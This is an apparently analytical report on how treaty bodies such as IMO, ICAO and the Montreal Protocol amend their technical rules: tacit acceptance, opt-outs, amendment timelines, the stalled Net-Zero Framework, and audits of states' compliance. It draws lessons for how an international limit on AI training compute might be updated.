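IMO's main pollution treaty is the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL), which governments adopted in 1973, a year before the new SOLAS. Article 16 of MARPOL contains a procedure similar to the one in SOLAS, but with a minimum objection period two months shorter. Acts Online's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act* (1986), a South African statute, reprints the text.

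| | SOLAS technical rules | MARPOL annexes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | At least 6 months | At least 6 months |
| Adoption | Two thirds of parties voting | Two thirds of parties voting |
| Objection period | At least 12 months; 24 unless the committee decides otherwise | At least 10 months |
| Objections that block the change | More than a third of parties, or parties with half of world tonnage | A third of parties, or parties with half of world tonnage |
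| Wait | 6 months | 6 months |
| Minimum update time | 24 months | 22 months |

These totals assume that the committee settles the text at its first meeting after the notice period.

MARPOL allows two exceptions to tacit acceptance that SOLAS does not allow for its technical rules. When the committee adopts a change to an annex, it can decide that the change needs explicit acceptance by two thirds of the parties, which together must have at least half of world tonnage. The change then binds only the parties that accepted it. Any party can also declare, before a change enters into force, that the change will not bind it without its express approval. This second exception suits a country whose constitution requires a parliamentary vote, because the other parties do not have to wait for that vote.

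A new annex always needs explicit acceptance, so states that want to regulate something new have a strong reason to fit it into an existing annex. Opponents have an equally strong reason to argue that it does not belong there.

### How long changes have taken

IMO says amendments usually take 18 to 24 months to enter into force under tacit acceptance. Eighteen months is the SOLAS minimum after adoption, with twelve months for objections and another six before the amendment takes effect. More than a dozen changes on i-law's list took longer than 24 months from adoption, and some took about four years. For example, the chapter requiring shipping companies to run a safety management system was adopted in May 1994 and became binding in July 1998.

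Governments came close to the minimum when they were responding to a disaster.

| Event | Adoption of new rules | Entry into force | Event to adoption | Adoption to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsizes, March 1987 | 21 April 1988 | 22 October 1989 | 13 months | 18 months |
| Ferry *Estonia* sinks, September 1994 | 29 November 1995 | 1 July 1997 | 14 months | 19 months |
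| Attacks in the United States, September 2001 | 12 December 2002 | 1 July 2004 | 15 months | 19 months |

The 2002 rules dealt with terrorism, and their requirements included security plans and security officers on ships and in ports. A conference of the parties adopted them by resolution. Panama Ship Registry's *IMO Instruments* dates the resolution to 12 December. After the worst terrorist attack in its history, the United States wanted the rules quickly, and few governments had any reason to resist. Even so, the rules did not become binding until nearly three years after the attack. The treaty's fixed periods took up more than half of that time, and governments could not have shortened them under the ordinary procedure.

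A rule that has entered into force may still not apply to most ships. Unless a SOLAS amendment provides otherwise, new structural requirements cover only ships whose construction begins after the amendment takes effect. The conference after the *Estonia* disaster extended a stability standard to existing ferries, but it gave those already close to the standard until October 2005 to comply fully. It could not agree on a stricter proposal that took account of water on the car deck, and instead allowed groups of states to adopt their own regional standards.

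### The accelerated procedure of 1994

In the early 1990s, IMO's Secretary-General tried to allow faster amendments in exceptional circumstances. He proposed cutting the notice period from six months to three and the time from adoption to entry into force from 18 months to 12, which would have reduced the total from 24 months to 15. The Maritime Safety Committee agreed, and also agreed that this change to Article VIII could itself be made through tacit acceptance.

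WMO reports that when the parties met in conference in May 1994, some doubted that this was allowed. They had good reason, because the convention requires explicit acceptance for changes to its articles, including Article VIII. If a committee could rewrite Article VIII by tacit acceptance, it could loosen every other safeguard in the same way.

After long discussion, the conference settled for a resolution that allows a conference of the parties, in exceptional circumstances, to cut the objection period for technical rules from twelve months to six. The notice period and the final wait stay at six months each, so the minimum update time falls to 18 months. Article VIII probably allows this because changes adopted by a conference follow the committee's timetable "unless the Conference decides otherwise", an option the committee itself does not have.

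The emergency procedure saves six months, but it requires a full conference, which takes time to organise. Conferences adopted further changes in 1995, 1997 and 2002, and each change took at least 18 months from adoption to enter into force. The parties could have used the emergency procedure to bring the security rules in sooner, but they did not. Six months may have been too little time to approve security plans for tens of thousands of ships.

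### Fixed dates every four years

In 1991 IMO's Maritime Safety Committee agreed that ordinary changes to SOLAS should enter into force together at four-year intervals. The practice lapsed, and the committee restored it in May 2014 through the *Guidance on entry into force of amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2014). The first date under the restored cycle was 1 January 2020, and the next was 1 January 2024.

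A change needs at least 18 months between adoption and entry into force. If the committee adopts it less than 18 months before one of the fixed dates, it takes effect on the next one. Rules adopted on 1 July 2018 could take effect 18 months later, in January 2020, but rules adopted a day later could not take effect until January 2024, 66 months after adoption. If adoptions were spread evenly over the four years, the average delay would be 42 months. Adding the six months' notice before adoption brings the expected update time to four years, twice the legal minimum.

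The committee does this by lengthening the objection period. It declared that one set of rules adopted in May 2016 would count as accepted on 1 July 2019, according to the resolution in *TS 7.2020 Amendments Int Conv SOLAS 1974* (2020), from the British government's treaty series. States had more than three years to object, though the treaty required only one.

The guidance does not give the committee's reason for the cycle. A likely reason is that shipyards and inspectors find one large revision at a known date easier to handle than a stream of small ones. The committee can act sooner after a serious accident or near miss if similar incidents are likely across much of the world fleet and the existing rules would not prevent them. It can also act sooner to keep up with changes in other international rules. Codes that already have their own revision schedule, such as the one on dangerous goods,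 keep it.

The committee has not always kept to the fixed dates. Changes adopted between 2016 and 2018 entered into force together on the first fixed date. But *TS 24.2026 Amendments SOLAS 1974* (2026) lists a group adopted between November 2022 and May 2024 that entered into force on 1 January 2026, halfway between two fixed dates. That was almost 38 months after the earliest adoption and 19 months after the latest.

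Governments thus choose most of the difference between the minimum and the usual time. They could change ship-safety rules in two years, but outside emergencies they often prefer to take longer. A faster treaty clause does not help if the people who have to comply need the time, as they do when they must rebuild a ship.

### National laws that follow the treaty

A treaty amendment can bind a state without binding its shipowners. In many countries, including the United Kingdom, a treaty has no effect in domestic courts until a statute or regulation implements it. If the national rule copies the treaty's text, someone has to amend it every time the treaty changes. The state can then fall behind its obligations for much the same reasons that slow ratification, even when nobody at home objects.

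Some countries avoid this by referring to the treaty "as amended". The national rule then requires ships to meet the version of the relevant SOLAS chapter currently in force, so a change at IMO also changes domestic law. British lawyers call this an ambulatory reference.

The United Kingdom's Merchant Shipping (Fire Protection) Regulations 2023, for example, took in rules that did not exist when ministers made them. In May 2024 IMO's safety committee adopted new requirements for detecting and containing fires, including significant ones for ferries. *MGN 713 (M) Fire protection regulations*, a British guidance note for shipowners, states that these requirements enter both SOLAS and the 2023 regulations with effect from 1 January 2026.

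Singapore implements amendments through its own regulations. MPA Singapore's *SC No. 8 of 2026* (2026) names the national regulations that will give effect to changes to radio and navigation equipment that the committee adopted in May 2026 and that enter into force on 1 January 2028. A well-staffed maritime ministry can update domestic law within the 18 months that SOLAS guarantees. If the whole procedure took only a few months, this separate update could easily become the slowest step.

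The drawback is that a legislature approves later rules without seeing them. Its main protection is the government's right to object at IMO, but only ministers can use that right, and only before the deadline. Parliaments seem to have tolerated this for sprinklers and fire doors, but they might be less willing to accept it for a limit that decides which companies can train the most capable AI models. As a compromise, a statute could follow the treaty automatically but give parliament a fixed period to instruct the government to object.

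### The Net-Zero Framework

For five decades states rarely disputed the use of tacit acceptance, because most changes to IMO treaties were technical. The Net-Zero Framework, a set of rules to cut greenhouse gas emissions from shipping, led to a dispute over the procedure.

In 2023, IMO's members set a target of net-zero emissions from international shipping by or around 2050. The framework was their main tool for reaching it. Ships above 5,000 gross tonnage would have to keep the greenhouse gases they emit per unit of energy below a limit that tightened every year. A ship over the limit could use credits from cleaner ships or pay into a fund, which would reward the use of very clean fuels and help developing countries. Governments planned to add the rules to Annex VI of MARPOL, which covers air pollution.

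IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee approved the draft in April 2025. It normally works by consensus, but this time it voted, with 63 states in favour, 16 against and 24 abstaining, according to IMarEST's *Experts' latest responses as IMO’s climate deal sets course*. gCaptain's *IMO delays adoption of global shipping carbon tax by one year* reports that the supporters included China, India, Japan and the whole European Union. The United States did not attend.

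Approval only released the text for circulation. The committee planned to adopt it just over six months later, at an extraordinary session in October, and the rules would then enter into force by tacit acceptance after another 16 months. The drafters relied on this timetable and left no room for delay. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), a commentary by a shipowners' association, explains that the text contained fixed calendar dates, with a first monitoring year starting on 1 January 2028.

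Over the summer the United States campaigned against the framework. It threatened supporting countries with tariffs and sanctions, according to Carbon Brief's *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*.

### The dispute over explicit acceptance

On the second day of the October session, the United States asked the committee to make the framework subject to explicit acceptance, MARPOL's other option. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia argued for a slower procedure because members were so divided and the costs to trade might be high. The American delegation accused supporters of using tacit acceptance to "stifle debate on this unprecedented proposal".

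Most of the countries that spoke, including Denmark, Canada, Australia and Kenya, wanted to keep tacit acceptance. India called it crucial, and Brazil said explicit acceptance sometimes does not work at all. Supporters added that nobody had questioned the procedure until that day. The World Shipping Council, an industry group, warned that explicit acceptance could mean uncertainty lasting "years or decades".

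Annex VI had 108 parties at the time, according to IMO. Under tacit acceptance, 36 of them would have to object in writing within ten months to block the framework. Under explicit acceptance, 72 would have to accept it, so 37 could block it by doing nothing. About a third of the parties can block the change under either procedure, but under explicit acceptance that third includes parties that are undecided or short-staffed, as did the group that held up the WTO customs agreement.

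The American argument had some merit, since MARPOL allows the committee to choose explicit acceptance and a scheme that collects large sums of money differs greatly from the usual technical rules. BIMCO, which wanted to keep tacit acceptance, also noted that the framework went well beyond MARPOL's normal content. But the proposal would have kept the fixed dates while leaving entry into force uncertain, and BIMCO thought some requirements might then have applied retroactively.

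### The vote to adjourn

The committee never voted on the acceptance procedure or on the framework. On Friday 17 October, Brazil asked for a roll-call vote on adoption. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year, an idea that came from Singapore, according to Herbert Engineering's *MEPC ES2 Meeting Brief*. IMO's lawyers advised that a procedural motion takes precedence over a substantive one, according to *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* by the environmental campaign group Seas At Risk. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions.

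Several governments had changed their positions since April. CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework* notes that China and India voted for the delay, while Japan, South Korea, Greece and Cyprus abstained.

Adjournment needed a simple majority, 54 of the 106 votes cast, while just over a third would have been enough to defeat adoption of the framework. Herbert Engineering put the opposition close to that third. But adjournment was in one sense easier to win, because a government under pressure from Washington could vote for more time without rejecting a climate measure it had supported in April. More governments could also vote on the motion, since only parties to Annex VI can vote on changing it. There are now 111 parties, according to Global Maritime Forum's *A guide to the IMO’s Net-Zero Framework*, and 127 delegations took part in the adjournment vote,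 so at least 16 of them could not have voted on adoption.

Three uncontroversial changes to Annex VI on the same session's agenda stalled along with the framework. One would have created an area with stricter air-pollution limits in the North-East Atlantic. DNV, a classification society that checks ships against international rules, calculated in *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025) that the framework could now enter into force on 1 March 2028 at the earliest.

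### The second deferral, December 2026

The committee planned to resume the extraordinary session on 4 December 2026. A working group that met the week before did not agree on a text. Most of the states that spoke there still supported the framework's design, according to a University College London summary quoted in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). But Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that several delegations had begun to argue that compulsory payments fall outside Annex VI. If that argument succeeded, the scheme would probably need a new annex or a new treaty, and both require explicit acceptance.

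On 30 November IMO reassigned the day reserved for the extraordinary session to the regular committee meeting. No vote took place on 4 December. IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, said that members were looking for a compromise and that forcing a decision could make later work on guidelines and verification harder (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

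The committee agreed instead on an outline for a new text, to be negotiated in April 2027. The rules would enter into force in 2029, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the framework's two levels of emission limits would become one, then split into two again at an unspecified date. Companies could invest in clean-shipping projects, and possibly earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. Tonga's delegation objected that the outline merely postponed the main disputes.

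Almost 20 months after the committee approved the first draft, the members had still not adopted anything. MARPOL's entire procedure can take as little as 22 months.

### Did tacit acceptance or carbon pricing cause the deadlock?

One explanation for the deadlock is that tacit acceptance moves the fight to the adoption vote. Under explicit acceptance, a government can vote for a change and never accept it, so its vote commits it to little. The Doha Amendment's eight-year delay, for example, came after its adoption. Under tacit acceptance, opponents who lose the vote have little chance of blocking the change later. Suppose 90 of Annex VI's 108 parties vote and adopt a change by 60 to 30. The 30 opponents need six more states to block it, and those must come from states that did not care enough to vote against it. A government that wants to stop a change has to do so before adoption, when threats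 of tariffs are most useful.

The rival explanation is that some states would refuse any international charge on emissions, so they would have resisted this one under any procedure.

IMO's other work partly supports the second explanation. The committee adopted the North-East Atlantic rules in the spring of 2026, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (2026). That was only about six months after the adjournment, with the same membership and the same annex, while the framework stayed blocked. IMO has also passed climate rules that put no price on emissions. It adopted energy-efficiency measures in 2011 and 2021, and a requirement for ships to report their fuel use entered into force in March 2018, after the objection period set out in IMO's resolution. So neither tacit acceptance nor climate policy by itself usually causes a deadlock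 at adoption.

In December 2026 the main dispute was again about money. The United States proposed a voluntary reward scheme. The concessions in the new outline concern payments and emission limits and do not change how the rules would enter into force.

The dispute in October 2025 was about the acceptance procedure as well as carbon pricing. If the procedure had made no difference, the United States would have gained nothing by trying to change it, and the other side would not have defended it so firmly. The classification society Bureau Veritas reported that the challenge to tacit acceptance "crystallised the divide" between delegations. China's conduct is the strongest evidence. According to Lloyd's List, it voted with the framework's supporters on the Tuesday but appeared to favour explicit acceptance on the Wednesday. This suggests that China could accept a carbon price but not one that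 would bind it by default, although it may have had other reasons, such as its trade negotiations with Washington.

The price explains why some states were determined to stop this change when they let others through, while tacit acceptance explains why the struggle came at adoption and was so intense. Tacit acceptance probably did not delay the framework. Under explicit acceptance, states might well have adopted the text in October 2025, but the shipping industry would then have spent years waiting for 72 governments to accept it.

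MARPOL lets any party refuse a change, yet opponents still fought hard against this one. Opting out would have gained the United States little, because foreign ships carry most American trade and would have paid the charge whatever Washington decided. MARPOL also bars parties from treating the ships of non-parties more favourably than their own. An opt-out reduces opposition only when it removes the burden the opponent is worried about. A state that opted out of a training-compute limit would escape nearly all of the burden of complying with it, so it would have less reason to block the change, though its rivals might then refuse the limit too.

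The talks in April 2027 should give better evidence. If governments weaken the price and then adopt the text by tacit acceptance with little argument, the price was the main obstacle. If some states again demand explicit acceptance, even for a weaker text, they have come to object to being bound by silence to anything expensive, and the procedure will be less useful for future expensive rules.

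## Aviation standards set by the ICAO Council

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, has 193 member states, but only the 36 on its Council vote on changes to its technical rules. Under IMO treaties, every party can vote on such changes. Once the ICAO Council has voted, a change can take effect in three months without any government ratifying it. In return, states have an unusually generous right to opt out of most of the rules at any time by giving notice.

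### How the Council changes an annex

The underlying treaty is the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which governments signed in Chicago in December 1944. Its main text covers lasting matters such as each state's sovereignty over its airspace. The technical rules are in 19 annexes, on subjects ranging from pilots' licences to aircraft noise. In 2014 the annexes contained around 12,000 provisions, according to ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices*. Some are standards, which ICAO considers necessary for safety or regularity and to which states "will conform". The rest are recommended practices, which it considers desirable and to which states "will endeavour to conform".

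Four articles of the Convention, which the United Nations (1948) published in its treaty series, govern changes to the annexes:

- Article 37 commits states to work together towards "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their aviation rules. It tells ICAO to adopt and amend standards on a list of subjects, and on any other matter that affects the safety, regularity or efficiency of air navigation.
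- Article 54(l) makes adopting standards one of the Council's duties. It adds that the Council designates them as annexes "for convenience".
- Article 90 requires a vote of two thirds of the Council, at a meeting called for that purpose. The Council then sends the text to every state. It takes effect after three months, or a longer period if the Council sets one, unless a majority of all the states register their disapproval first.
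- Article 38 requires a state that does not follow a standard to notify ICAO of the difference between the standard and its own practice.

Two thirds of the Council is 24 members. The article requires two thirds of all members, not of votes cast, so an absence or an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Any 13 members can therefore stop a change, but no single state has a veto. Some changes pass easily. When the Council changed the rules on recognising foreign pilots' licences in 2017, 35 members voted in favour and one was absent, according to the *Report on ICAO Council 210th session* by Poland's Civil Aviation Authority.

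The states outside the Council can defeat a change only if 97 of the 193 members disapprove in time. That has never happened, according to imibo's *ICAO Amendment Process*, an undated guide. This is only weak evidence that members have liked every change, because nearly a hundred governments would have to write to ICAO within a few months, and a government that dislikes a rule can notify a difference on its own. Some governments also decide in advance not to object. A European Union (2020) decision on changes to the rules for operating aircraft, for example, instructed all EU member states not to register disapproval and to notify ICAO that they would comply.

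ICAO's Assembly, in which every member has a vote, elects the Council every three years. The Assembly must give adequate representation to the states of chief importance in air transport, to those that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and to each of the world's main regions. The largest aviation powers can therefore normally expect a seat. A state without a seat may take part in Council discussions that especially affect it, but it cannot vote.

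Changing the Convention itself takes much longer than changing the Council's standards. Under Article 94, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the Assembly and ratification by at least two thirds of the members, and it binds only those that ratify it. The Assembly voted in 1989 to add four members to ICAO's technical commission, and in 1990 to enlarge the Council from 33 members to 36. Neither amendment was in force by January 2000, according to the foreword to ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000).

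### How far a standard binds

Article 38 applies to a state that "finds it impracticable" to comply with a standard or "deems it necessary" to have different rules. The state decides this for itself, and the Council cannot refuse. When the Council changes a standard, a state that will not follow the change has 60 days from adoption to give notice. For other departures, the article requires "immediate" notice but sets no deadline, so a government can comply with a standard for ten years and then stop. Under SOLAS and the World Health Organization's health regulations, by contrast, a government that wants to opt out of a change has to act before a deadline.

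States and lawyers have disagreed about whether a rule that states can opt out of so easily is binding at all. When Panama signed the Convention, it declared that the annexes "constitute recommendations only, and not binding obligations". Some of the Convention's wording supports this view. Article 37 commits states to cooperate towards as much uniformity as is practicable, which is less than a promise to obey, and the phrase "for convenience" suggests that calling the standards annexes does not make them part of the treaty.

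On the other view, a standard binds every state that has not notified a difference. ICAO takes this position in its account of the annexes, describing each state as bound either to put a standard into practice or to report how its own practice differs. Article 90 also fits this view better, since it would be odd to let a majority of states prevent a standard from taking effect if standards bound nobody. Panama may have read the text this way too, because it would hardly have needed a reservation if the annexes were already optional.

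The two views lead to different results only for a state that neither complies with a standard nor notifies a difference. If standards are recommendations, that state has broken only its duty to report. If they bind by default, it has also broken the standard and may be responsible for the consequences, such as an accident that kills another country's citizens. Many states are probably in this position, because most have been poor at reporting differences.

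The rule is stricter over the high seas. Article 12 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), reprinted by PacLII, requires each state to ensure that aircraft on its register follow the local rules of flight wherever they are. Over the high seas, where there are no local rules, "the rules in force shall be those established under this Convention". ICAO treats Annex 2, the rules of the air, as the rules that Article 12 refers to, and states cannot notify differences from them there. So 24 governments can change the law for civil aircraft from 193 countries, and a state that disagrees can block the change only if 96 others join it.

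Few international bodies have a power like this, and states had particular reasons to grant it. No country owns the airspace over the high seas, so a common rule there displaces no national law. Two aircraft approaching each other also have to turn the same way to avoid a collision, even if their governments disagree with the rule. The power is narrow, because it covers only how aircraft fly and manoeuvre, and the Convention does not apply to military, customs or police aircraft. A training-compute limit would apply to data centres on national territory, some of them perhaps military, so governments would have much less reason to give up their opt-out.

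### From proposal to applicability date

Most of the time needed to adopt a standard goes into drafting. A proposal may come from an accident investigation, a state, the industry or ICAO's Assembly. A panel of experts from governments and industry turns it into a draft. For most annexes, the draft then goes to the Air Navigation Commission, which advises the Council on technical matters. The commission sends it to states and industry for comment, revises it and recommends a final text. ICAO estimates that adoption takes about two years from the first proposal, though according to its *How long does it take for States to develop and agree on*, this varies with the subject and its priority.

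An adopted change becomes part of the annex on its effective date, once the period for disapproval has ended. States must start applying it on its applicability date unless they have notified a difference. The Council usually adopts changes in March, with an effective date in July and an applicability date in November, when aviation authorities also update their charts and published procedures.

| Stage | Usual length | What happens |
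|---|---|---|
| Drafting | About two years | Experts write the change, states and industry comment, and the commission revises it |
| Disapproval | About four months | The change fails if a majority of states object |
| Preparation | About four months | States amend their national rules and notify differences |

The 2024 changes followed this pattern. On 18 March the Council adopted new rules for helicopters. In a letter to its members, ICAO (2024) gave 22 July as the effective date and asked for replies on differences and compliance by 28 October. Under Article 38, notices of differences were due 60 days after adoption, on 17 May, so in practice ICAO gives states more than five extra months. According to a second letter from ICAO (2024), a change on locating aircraft in distress had the same effective date and became applicable on 28 November.

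The whole process therefore takes roughly 32 months. A SOLAS change takes about four years on the fixed cycle, but the two figures are not quite comparable, because ICAO's includes expert drafting, while IMO's count starts at the formal proposal, after much of the drafting is done. The time after adoption is easier to compare, at about eight months for ICAO and at least 18 months for IMO outside the emergency procedure.

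The Convention would allow ICAO to go much faster, since it requires no notice or consultation before the Council votes and only a three-month wait afterwards. ICAO moves more slowly because of a standing Assembly resolution, reproduced in ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, a paper the Council prepared in July 2013. Under the resolution, the Council is to consult states before it acts, and they should have at least three months to comment. There is an exception when the Council thinks urgent action is necessary. If the Council used that exception and had a text ready, the legal minimum update time would be a little over three months.

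Under the same resolution, ICAO should amend each annex no more than once a calendar year, to keep national rules stable. An AI agreement with a similar rule could not lower a training-compute limit in March and again in September, however quickly its council could vote. Drafters could easily leave out such a rule, though, because ICAO's is not part of the Convention.

### Three urgent changes

After the attacks of September 2001, the Council amended Annex 17, which deals with security. It adopted Amendment 10 on 7 December 2001, and the new rules became applicable on 1 July 2002. They covered subjects such as screening, access to restricted areas and protection of the cockpit, and extended some security requirements to domestic flights. The Council used the ordinary procedure for changing an annex, and the rules applied less than ten months after the attacks. IMO's security rules, which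 responded to the same attacks, took nearly three years to become binding.

The Council separately amended Annex 6, on the operation of aircraft, to require airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors on larger passenger aircraft by November 2003. The Council adopted Annex 17 in 1974 and had amended it 18 times by the time of ICAO's *Annex 17 Aviation Security* (2022), or about once every two years and eight months.

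The loss of Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 on 8 March 2014 led to a slower change. Searchers could not find the aircraft, partly because nobody had been following its position. In November 2015 the Council adopted Amendment 39 to Annex 6, Part I, which requires airlines to track large passenger aircraft over oceans and remote areas at least every 15 minutes. AIN's *ICAO Adopts 15-min. Interval Position Reporting* (2015) gives March 2016 as the effective date and 8 November 2018 as the applicability date, 56 months after the aircraft disappeared.

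Missing equipment explains little of that delay. Aviation Today (2018) reported that most major airlines could already meet the requirement, and Aviation Week's *ICAO Postpones Distress Tracking Mandate* reported that most airliners already had suitable satellite communications. The disapproval period took only about four of the 36 months between adoption and application. The Council chose to add the rest, presumably to give smaller airlines and national authorities time to prepare.

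A second tracking rule did depend on new equipment. It requires new aircraft to be able to transmit their position automatically, once a minute, when they are in distress. The Council first set a date of 1 January 2021, then postponed it to 2023. In July 2022 it adopted another amendment that moved the date to 1 January 2025, as ICAO's *ADS Guidance* explains. That was almost eleven years after the loss of MH370, yet an ICAO bulletin reported that some manufacturers would still miss the deadline because certification of the equipment was running late, and that some states were granting national exemptions.

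In a paper for the 2022 ICAO Assembly, published that August, the United States and Thailand complained that some applicability dates had been "not achievable from the outset". Each postponement also requires a new amendment. They suggested introducing difficult requirements as recommended practices first, then turning them into standards once the technology is ready.

The ban on lithium-ion batteries was the fastest of these changes. Tests had shown that a fire in densely packed batteries could overwhelm the fire protection in an aircraft's cargo hold. According to a press release from ICAO (2016), the Council banned the batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft on 22 February 2016, and the ban took effect 39 days later, on 1 April. It did not cover batteries inside equipment or those that passengers carry. The Council intended the ban to last only until ICAO had a new packaging standard,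 which it expected by 2018.

The Council imposed the ban without amending an annex. ICAO's *Amendment to the Technical Instructions for the Safe Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2016) shows that the Council instead approved addenda to the Technical Instructions, a detailed manual on dangerous goods. Annex 18 obliges states to ensure that people follow this manual, including any changes ICAO publishes between editions. States accepted that duty when the annex took effect, so the Council can change the manual without giving them three months to disapprove. The British regulations that follow SOLAS "as amended" work similarly, but here one international text refers to another. States can still adopt different rules if they tell ICAO.

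| Cause | Instrument | Adoption | Applicability | Adoption to applicability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks of September 2001 | Amendment 10 to Annex 17 | 7 December 2001 | 1 July 2002 | Under 7 months |
| Loss of MH370, March 2014 | Amendment 39 to Annex 6, Part I | November 2015 | 8 November 2018 | 36 months |
| Fire tests on lithium-ion batteries | Addenda to the Technical Instructions | 22 February 2016 | 1 April 2016 | 39 days |

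The choice of instrument explains only part of the difference. If the Council had put the battery ban in an annex, it would have had to wait at least three months, so using the manual saved about two months. The changes to Annex 6 and Annex 17 went through the same legal procedure, yet one took five times as long as the other after adoption. What a rule requires seems to matter more. An airline can stop accepting a type of cargo within weeks, and shippers could still send the batteries on cargo aircraft. Fitting a new device takes years, especially if nobody has certified it yet.

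By this standard, lowering a training-compute limit should be quick, because a developer can comply by not starting a training run. Any new monitoring equipment inspectors needed to check the limit would take longer, as with the distress transmitters.

The Technical Instructions are also a model for writing such a limit. An annex could oblige states to enforce whatever number appears in a lower-level document, and a council could then change the number in weeks. The drawback is that governments would be accepting the number without having seen it, as they do with national laws that follow SOLAS automatically.

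Documents below the annexes are not always binding. ICAO issues "procedures for air navigation services", which the Council approves for worldwide use. According to ICAO, these lack the status of standards, and states have no duty under Article 38 to notify ICAO of differences from them, although states must publish significant differences nationally. The Technical Instructions have a stronger legal effect because an annex requires states to enforce them.

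### How well states report their differences

An opt-out by notice is useful to other states only if governments send the notices. ICAO's audits found that more than 70% of states had no effective system for identifying differences from ICAO standards and notifying ICAO of them, according to GlobalSpec's summary of an ICAO manual. The finding prompted a study that ICAO appears to have presented in July 2013, so the figure probably dates from that year or shortly before. There seems to be no later public figure.

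In its 2013 paper, the Council called the situation "far from satisfactory" and gave several reasons. Most of the states that failed to meet their obligations had no effective procedures for identifying and reporting differences. Of the audited states, 52% had no formal training programme for the staff involved. Some states had trouble interpreting standards after translating them into their own language. In others, aviation was a much lower government priority than health and education.

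ICAO was partly responsible too, because it had changed the annexes so often over the previous five years that many states could not keep up. It was also slow to publish the differences that states reported, taking an average of 22 months after the change became applicable in some cases, and 45 months in the worst case. The paper suggests that this discouraged governments from reporting, since the information was out of date by the time it was published. ICAO has since moved to an electronic filing system.

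These failures are evidence that a faster procedure doesn't necessarily produce faster compliance. If a council adopts changes faster than ministries can process them, states may be bound by rules their officials don't know about. The failures also mean that when a state has notified no differences from a standard, other governments can't tell whether it complies or has nobody checking.

Governments would find it easier to report departures from an AI agreement than from ICAO's standards. ICAO's members have to compare thousands of provisions with their national rules, whereas a training-compute limit is a single number, and only a few countries have developers who could exceed it. But the consequences of a missing notice could be worse. If a government quietly let a developer exceed the limit, its rivals might learn of it only after the model existed.

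### Audits and access to foreign airspace

ICAO's Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) checks whether each government can supervise its aviation industry, rather than relying on states to report on themselves. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions about USOAP*, auditors examine eight elements of a national oversight system and whether the state has put ICAO's safety standards into effect. They then give each state a score for "effective implementation".

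At the end of 2024 the average score worldwide was 67.71%, according to a paper ICAO prepared for its Assembly. Accident investigation scored lowest, at 56.05%. ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022 2024* gives a slightly higher average of 68.67% for the audits of 2022 to 2024 alone. Neither average updates the 70% finding, which was about whether states had a system for notifying differences. A state could score well on oversight and still fail to report where its rules depart from the standards. The average also counts every country equally, so it is a poor measure of how much of the world's air traffic is well supervised.

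The audits matter mainly because other governments can act on them. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) wrote that ICAO gives each audited authority a full confidential report, which officials of other member states can also obtain. At that time, the public saw only what the state chose to release. Anyone can now use ICAO's online tool, *Safety Audit Results*, to compare countries' scores by subject.

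The Convention gives governments several ways to use this information. Under Article 6, an airline needs a country's permission to run scheduled flights there. Under Article 33, states must recognise each other's certificates for aircraft and crews, but only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. Under Articles 39 and 40, if an aircraft or pilot falls short of a standard, the certificate or licence must list the shortcomings, and the aircraft or pilot can then fly internationally only with the permission of each country entered.

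A state can opt out of a standard by sending a notice, but other states do not have to admit that state's aircraft. The United States assesses whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add flights to American airports. The European Union publishes a list of airlines that it bans from its airspace. In 2015, after an ICAO audit found serious weaknesses in Thailand's oversight, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding new flights, and the United States later downgraded the country's rating. Thailand had to reform its aviation authority before its airlines could expand normally again.

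ICAO also has formal penalties, but they are harder to use. The Council reports breaches of the Convention to all members. If it rules on a dispute between states and an airline ignores the final decision, every member must close its airspace to that airline. The Assembly must suspend the voting rights of a state that fails to comply. These penalties depend on one government bringing a case against another, while a government worried about safety can refuse permission to land.

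This kind of pressure works best on countries that need access to foreign airports more than other countries need access to theirs. Few governments would turn away American or Chinese airlines because of a notified difference. The pressure also has little effect on airlines that fly only domestic routes.

The same limits would apply to AI, and probably more strongly. International flights need permission to land in other countries, but a developer can train a model in a domestic data centre without any other government's permission. Other states would have to withhold something else, such as advanced chips or the right to sell AI services in their markets. That could deter a country that imports its chips, but it would have much less effect on one that makes its own and has a large domestic market.

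## The Montreal Protocol's adjustments to phase-out schedules

When the parties to the Montreal Protocol tighten their limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the adjustment binds every party without ratification, usually eight to ten months after its adoption. Parties cannot opt out by sending a notice, as ICAO members usually can with a new standard, so a government that refuses to comply has to leave the treaty.

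The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. In the 1970s scientists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, can destroy ozone. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. It limits how much of each listed chemical a party may produce and consume, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports. Developing countries get later deadlines, and the delay was originally ten years.

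### Article 2(9), step by step

The procedure for adjustments is in Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987):

1. The parties start from an assessment of their existing limits. Since 1990 they have had to carry one out at least every four years, using reports from panels of experts.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
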